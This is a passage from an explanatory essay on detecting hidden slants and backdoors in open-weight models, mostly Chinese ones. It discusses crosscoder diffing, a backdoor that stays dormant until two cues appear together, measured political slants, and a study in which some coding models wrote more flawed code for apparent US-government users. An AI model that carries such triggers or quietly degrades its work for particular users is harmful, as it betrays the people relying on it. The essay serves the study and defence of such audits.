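Lamerton and Roger's auditors never found the planted loyalty without the politician's name, but they worked only with the model's inputs and outputs. People who download a model's weights can also look inside it, and this has worked. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to compare the internal activity of two models without specifying in advance what to look for. The method found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and the researchers then tested these features with 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom. Someone still has to pick out the interesting features from long lists, where these two were numbers 21,581 and 114,563 respectively.

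Open weights also let a tester rule out causes outside the model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on their own servers, where the developer could not have added a filter or a hidden prompt. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether a closed model's behavior comes from a filter or from its weights.

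But the successes concern behaviour that appears whenever someone raises the subject. Banerjee and Aarne consider such broad slants fairly easy to detect, because a tester only has to ask about politics many times. They also describe a backdoor that stays dormant until it gets two cues at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. A tester who supplies only one cue won't trigger it. The third premise therefore holds for narrow, hidden changes but not for broad ones.

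The House committees also warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Uren calls this "a bit handwavy" and says he would expect hard-to-detect risks in any AI system, wherever it was made. He is right that the difficulty is general, but the committees could answer that such a risk is more troubling when a hostile government may have helped create it.

Even when a test finds a slant, it seldom reveals who or what put it there. US government testers have measured two such slants. In September 2025 NIST reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which agreed with about 26% of Party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. The American think tank CNAS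 (2026) takes CAISI's reports on Chinese models as evidence of "deep ideological alignment" with the Party. That phrase fairly describes the 2025 results in Chinese, but CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, and its assessment of GLM-5.2 did not measure political slant either.

There are at least four explanations for Kimi's answers:

- **A legal duty.** Moonshot may have trained the model to satisfy the censors, who care most about what people read in Chinese.
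- **Training data.** Text in Chinese has often passed through censorship or come from state media, so a model could learn the Party's line from it without anyone at Moonshot intending this.
- **An owner.** The head of the company may agree with the Party, or want its favour, and ask for more than the law requires.
- **An insider.** An employee may have added the examples.

All four could produce the same gap between Chinese and English. Comparing any two of them shows why the measurement does not help much:

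P(law | slant) / P(insider | slant) = [P(slant | law) / P(slant | insider)] × [P(law) / P(insider)]

If both causes would make the slant about equally likely, the first bracket on the right is close to 1, and the test barely changes the odds the tester started with. When the subject is Tiananmen Square, those starting odds strongly favour the law as the cause, because the rules are public and every Chinese developer has to follow them. The tester would then be blaming the law because of the rules, not because of the test result.

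Other studies complicate even the easy case. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compared 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models on questions about political figures and found refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly fitted to the provider's home audience. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a gap of 38 percentage points between how Amazon's Nova treated subjects sensitive to the Party and how it treated other subjects. Nova was the only non-Chinese model with a strong effect. Chinese content rules are unlikely to explain this, since Amazon is an American company, and the paper suggests that Nova's training data may be the cause.

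Researchers have got furthest with DeepSeek's R1. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 questions that the model censored, and found the censorship in the model itself, not only in DeepSeek's online service. This narrows the cause to training, most plausibly post-training that DeepSeek did to comply with the law. The finding does not show whether anyone at the company went further than the law required.

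A behaviour may even originate at another company. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of training on answers they had extracted from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If the agencies are right, a Chinese model could have picked up a slant that somebody planted in an American one. Training on another model's output doesn't reliably pass on its behaviour, though. *R1dacted* found that censorship passed imperfectly to models trained on R1's output. Semafor reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but a model that the American firm CTGT trained on its output acknowledged the evidence. CTGT sells customised models, so it has some interest in showing that the method is safe.

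#### Code for the US government

In May 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton looked for something closer to a backdoor. It ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and Claude Opus 4.6, varying who the user appeared to be. Help Net Security reports that three of the Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the user seemed to work for the US government. In one test, Qwen3-Coder's code for an internal administration tool had about 130% more flaws when written for a government agency than for an unnamed user. Claude's code became more secure with the same change.

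A saboteur would want this, and no published rule requires it. But Booz Allen says its evidence does not show deliberate insertion, and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. A model that has learned to be wary of sensitive subjects may also do worse work when one comes up, without anyone planning it.

The differences between the Chinese models are more informative than the average. All four developers are subject to the same laws, yet their models refused between 8% and 80% of coding tasks that touched on subjects such as Taiwanese independence. The fourth Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had the fewest security flaws overall, fewer than Claude. A buyer who knew only that a model was Chinese could not have predicted how often it would refuse these tasks or how many security flaws it would have.

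### How much should the publisher count?

A fact that does not settle a question can still be good evidence, and the difficulty of auditing makes this more important. Let π be the chance, before any test, that a model contains a hidden change, and a the chance that an audit would find one if it were there. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result:

P(hidden change | clean audit) = π(1 − a) / (1 − πa)

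Suppose π is 2%. A good audit that finds 90% of changes leaves a 0.2% chance of an undetected change, while a poor one that finds 10% leaves a 1.8% chance. When audits are poor, a buyer has to rely mostly on π, and a publisher's country, record and internal controls are among the few things that help estimate it. The third premise therefore gives buyers a reason to pay more attention to the publisher, though it also means their estimate will be rough.

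How much the publisher's country should matter depends on who is using the model. A defence contractor in Virginia has good reason to take Chinese law seriously, because Beijing would plausibly make an effort to target it. A bicycle shop that uses a Chinese model to answer customers has little to fear from Beijing, and at least as much reason to worry about someone like Northwick's friend, who could work for a developer in any country.

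The House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An article from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, opposes broader proposals to bar Americans from using Chinese open models, and urges lawmakers to "regulate conduct, not code". One can accept both positions. Where a hidden change could do enormous damage, a somewhat higher risk justifies choosing another supplier, even without proof of a backdoor. But it would be a mistake to exempt the American replacement from the same checks.

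A ban by nationality also depends on knowing where a model came from. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files then revealed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen, and Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5. Any of these firms could have removed an unwanted behaviour during further training, but only by luck if it did not know the behaviour was there.

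Some precautions work even when a model's user doesn't know who might have changed it. According to Uren, the delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that it checks model files with cryptographic hashes and treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. The hashes protect only against a swapped file. Treating outputs as untrusted is more useful, because a guardrail that blocks a dangerous action works whether an intern, an owner or a government caused it. Such a guardrail would do much less against a model that gave sensible advice but mentioned Northwick slightly too often.
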